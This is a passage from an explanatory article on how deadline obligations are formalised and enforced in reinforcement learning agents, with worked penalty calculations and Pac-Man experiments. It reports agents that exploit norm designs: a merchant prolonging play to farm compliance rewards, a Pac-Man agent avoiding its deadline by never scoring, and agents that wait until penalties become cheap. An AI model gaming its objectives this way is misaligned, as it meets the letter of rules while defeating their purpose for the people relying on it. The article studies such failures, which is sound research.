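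The checker also found a mistake in a norm. Gasparini and colleagues wanted exactly one member to intercept each boat, so they wrote a duty with the goal "the number of interceptors is one". The mistake is easy to make because the goal reads correctly in English, but the checker showed that a drone and a helicopter can both intercept the same boat without violating the norm. If the drone arrives first, the goal becomes true and the duty ends, so the helicopter can then join without consequences. "Exactly one" needs two norms: an achievement obligation for the first interceptor and a prohibition on a second.

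### What a learning agent has to remember

Model checking needs a model, which designers often don't have. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It learns a policy, which selects an action in each state, and the best policy maximises the expected total of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

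The policy sees only the current state, and this usually does not show whether a duty is pending. A merchant who is on the road at noon may or may not have to be at the market by sunset, depending on where the merchant was that morning. The standard solution is to run a small automaton alongside the environment and let the agent see its state. For one achievement obligation, three states are enough:

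| State | What happens | Next state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | the trigger occurs, with neither p nor d | pending | none |
| Pending | neither p nor d | pending | none |
| Pending | p, before d | idle | none |
| Pending | d, before p | violated | yes |
| Violated | nothing further needed | idle | none |

The "idle" state covers duties that have not begun, have been fulfilled or have lapsed. If the deadline is a number of steps after the trigger and the environment has no visible clock, "pending" must be split into one state for each remaining step, like the patrol's timers. The automaton also handles overlapping invoices wrongly, as the earlier systems do, because one payment settles both.

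The agent then learns over pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, with another automaton state added for each additional duty. Ten duties that can each be idle or pending multiply the number of states by 1,024. In *Reward Machines and Norms*, Alechina and Logan (2025) build such automata from norms of the form (cond, p, d) by first translating the norms into a temporal formula. They warn that in the worst case the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Their example is a railway simulation in which a train that detects a future conflict with an oncoming train must turn onto another track before the conflict occurs. The deadline d is the conflict that the duty is meant to prevent, so d never occurs if the train turns in time. A definition that requires d to occur eventually would exclude this duty.

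*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an earlier agent by Neufeld that does not use an automaton. The agent learns separate estimates of each action's expected reward and expected violations. It detects violations by comparing the norms with the labels of the current state, so it can handle a deadline only if a label already marks the duty as pending.

### Rewarding compliance

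In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) steered a learning agent by giving it an extra reward for satisfying temporal formulas. The name comes from the device that keeps robots obedient in *Star Wars*. An authority writes the formulas, possibly in terms of features of the world that the agent doesn't use.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewarding compliance backfires when norms are conditional. An agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the norm is not in force, so it collects the reward at every such step and has a reason to prolong the game. In their example, a merchant earns 50 points for gathering a piece of wood or ore and 100 for each piece sold, and must not take wood from trees. With a discount factor of 0.9, no compliance reward works, because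 it would have to be above 103.1 per step to outweigh the profit from the wood, but below 60 to keep the merchant from staying among bandits for as long as possible to collect it.

They therefore turned the method round and punished violations, with Anderson's reduction as their model. A *normative restraining bolt* is a list of formulas that describe violations, each with a penalty. For an achievement obligation the formula is

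F(trigger ∧ (¬p U d)).

Because "until" excludes its end point, an agent that achieves p exactly at the deadline counts as late. With a penalty of 50 for failing to reach the market before sunset, the merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

### The price of being late

A penalty does not always have this effect. Suppose an agent must deliver a message by step 10 and can try once at each step from 0 to 10. Each attempt reduces its reward by 2 and fails with probability 0.3. If the message is still undelivered after step 10, the agent receives a penalty of 5. The discount factor is 0.9.

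To find the best policy, we start at the deadline and work backwards, comparing the expected cost of trying now with that of waiting.

| Step | Try now | Wait | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 | 5 | try |
| 9 | 2 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 3.5 ≈ 2.95 | 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 | try |
| 8 | 2 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 2.945 ≈ 2.80 | 0.9 × 2.945 ≈ 2.65 | wait |

Waiting is even better at every earlier step, so the agent does nothing until step 9. It tries then, and tries again at step 10 if the first attempt fails. It misses the deadline if both attempts fail, which happens 9% of the time. An agent that started at step 0 would miss it about two times in a million. But its expected cost, measured from step 0, would be 2.74, compared with 1.14 for the agent that waits.

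If a human messenger with nothing else to do behaved like this, we would call it negligent. Yet the agent has learned correctly, and more training would not change its behaviour. The penalty is a price, and at this price a 9% chance of paying is a good deal. The formal definitions of O(p ≤ d) do not help here, since they require a violation at d if p has not come about and leave open how bad the violation is. The same obligation is compatible with all of these agents:

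| Penalty | First attempt | Chance of missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | 100% |
| 3 | step 10 | 30% |
| 5 | step 9 | 9% |
| 10 | step 8 | 2.7% |
| 30 | step 7 | 0.8% |
| 200,000 | step 0 | 0.0002% |

Discounting alone causes the late start. Without it, the agent would start at step 0 if the penalty were above 2.86 and never try if it were lower. This is awkward because people mostly choose the discount factor for other reasons, such as keeping an endless sum of rewards finite. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a designer may already have tuned it to the agent's main task. The same setting then also determines how diligently the agent works to meet deadlines.

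The designer can instead drop the penalty and limit the chance of a breach directly. If a miss is allowed at most 1% of the time, the optimal policy among those that wait and then keep trying starts at step 7. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) includes a duty of this form, which requires a probability of at least 0.7 of reaching a checkpoint. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also treats duties as constraints on how the agent improves its policy. Somebody still has to choose the 1% limit, but a customer or a regulator can argue about that number, unlike a penalty of 30.

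### Computing the penalties

Another option is to give the duty strict priority over the agent's task. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective, lets the designer rank the norms, and computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. With the duty ranked first, the messenger would have to start at step 0, and the smallest penalty that enforces the ranking is about 190,000.

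In the paper's example, a merchant's first priority is to reach the market before sunset and its second is to avoid dangerous areas, although the only way to the market leads through one. With the second norm alone, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. With both, it passes through the first dangerous area and avoids a second, more profitable one. The computed penalties are 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important duty has the smaller penalty. This is because the merchant already has an incentive to go to the market, whereas the penalty for danger must outweigh the profit from the second dangerous area. The sizes of the penalties therefore don't measure how serious the breaches are.

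The paper proves that a policy which is optimal for every norm minimises the *discounted* number of violations. Such a policy can commit more violations than another if it commits them later. With a discount factor of 0.9, one violation at step 1 counts as 0.9, while violations at steps 10 and 11 together count as about 0.66. This problem does not arise for a single duty with a fixed deadline, like the messenger's.

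On a small map, computing the penalties for the merchant's two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. Strict priority also has a drawback, which the same group acknowledged a year later. A self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions will stay in the garage, because every journey carries some risk. Tulcan's *Built to Behave* (2026) compares the different restraining bolts and adds one that permits a violation when the values behind the norm justify it.

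### Eating a ghost before 100 points

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) extended the method to neural networks and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each ghost eaten and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point per step. One of the norms, "hungry", is a deadline obligation to eat a ghost before reaching a score of 100. The network receives the automaton states as input, along with either 83 features of the game or an image of the screen. To find suitable penalties, the researchers sampled 100 combinations for each set of norms and scored the resulting behaviour.

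The experiments used two common learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. Results are averages over 20 trained agents that played 10,000 games each. A separate norm, "vegan", forbids eating ghosts. The deadline obligation, "hungry", takes priority when the two conflict.

| Norms | Algorithm | Deadline missed | Ghosts eaten per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% | 3.71 | 1,490 |
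| None | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 1,498 |
| Hungry | DQN | 12% | – | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 5.6% | – | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 909 |

The method works with PPO. The agent meets the deadline in most games and loses little of its score. When it also has to be vegan, it eats almost exactly one ghost per game, as the deadline requires.

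The DQN agent with both norms missed the deadline in at most 41% of its games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. It therefore did neither in at least half of its games, which is possible only if the score never reached 100. A ghost may have caught the player early in some of these games, but the player can also comply by not scoring. In Broersen's terms this is not a real deadline, because the agent can put off d forever.

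The end point of "until" matters here too. A ghost is worth 200 points, so eating the first one takes the score past 100 in the same step. A literal reading of the violation formula would then count nearly every ghost eaten on time as late. The low violation rates for PPO suggest that the program registers the ghost before the new score.

Learning from images was harder. With "hungry" alone, DQN agents missed the deadline in 14% of games on average, and 7% in the best trial. When the researchers combined it with "vegan", training failed. They blame the delayed penalty for passing up a ghost, which comes only when the score reaches 100, while the penalty for eating one is immediate. Longer deadlines would presumably make this worse. The comparison with rival methods covers only prohibitions, because those methods cannot represent achievement obligations.

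*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) avoids the delay by using planning instead. Its agents normally maximise reward, but as soon as an obligation's condition is met, they switch to a second mode and plan to achieve what it requires, treating the obligation as a current goal rather than a distant penalty.

### Late fulfilment in trained agents

None of these restraining bolts represents late fulfilment. After a violation the automaton returns to idle, so that the agent is not penalised repeatedly for one breach and the system can detect the next. Neufeld and colleagues explain that this avoids punishing an agent that has put things right, but the automaton resets even if the agent has not done so. A player who eats a ghost at 150 points gains nothing under "hungry", and a merchant who misses sunset no longer has a duty to go to the market,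 so the only reason left to go is a possible sale. The patrol's duty to intercept also expires on violation.

This suits the wedding cake but not the invoice. A designer could add a second violation formula with a later deadline e:

F(trigger ∧ (¬p U (d ∧ (¬p U e)))).

An agent that misses the first deadline d but achieves p before the second deadline e would then receive one penalty, and an agent that never achieves p would receive two. Restraining bolts can already handle contrary-to-duty obligations, so this needs no new mechanism, though the calculation from the messenger example would apply again to the second deadline.

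Well-trained agents rarely breach their obligations, so it is also hard to observe what they do after a breach. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the researchers therefore made the agent take the wrong step, then checked from the resulting state whether the obligation that should follow the breach was true. The same test would show whether an agent that has missed its deadline still has a duty to deliver.
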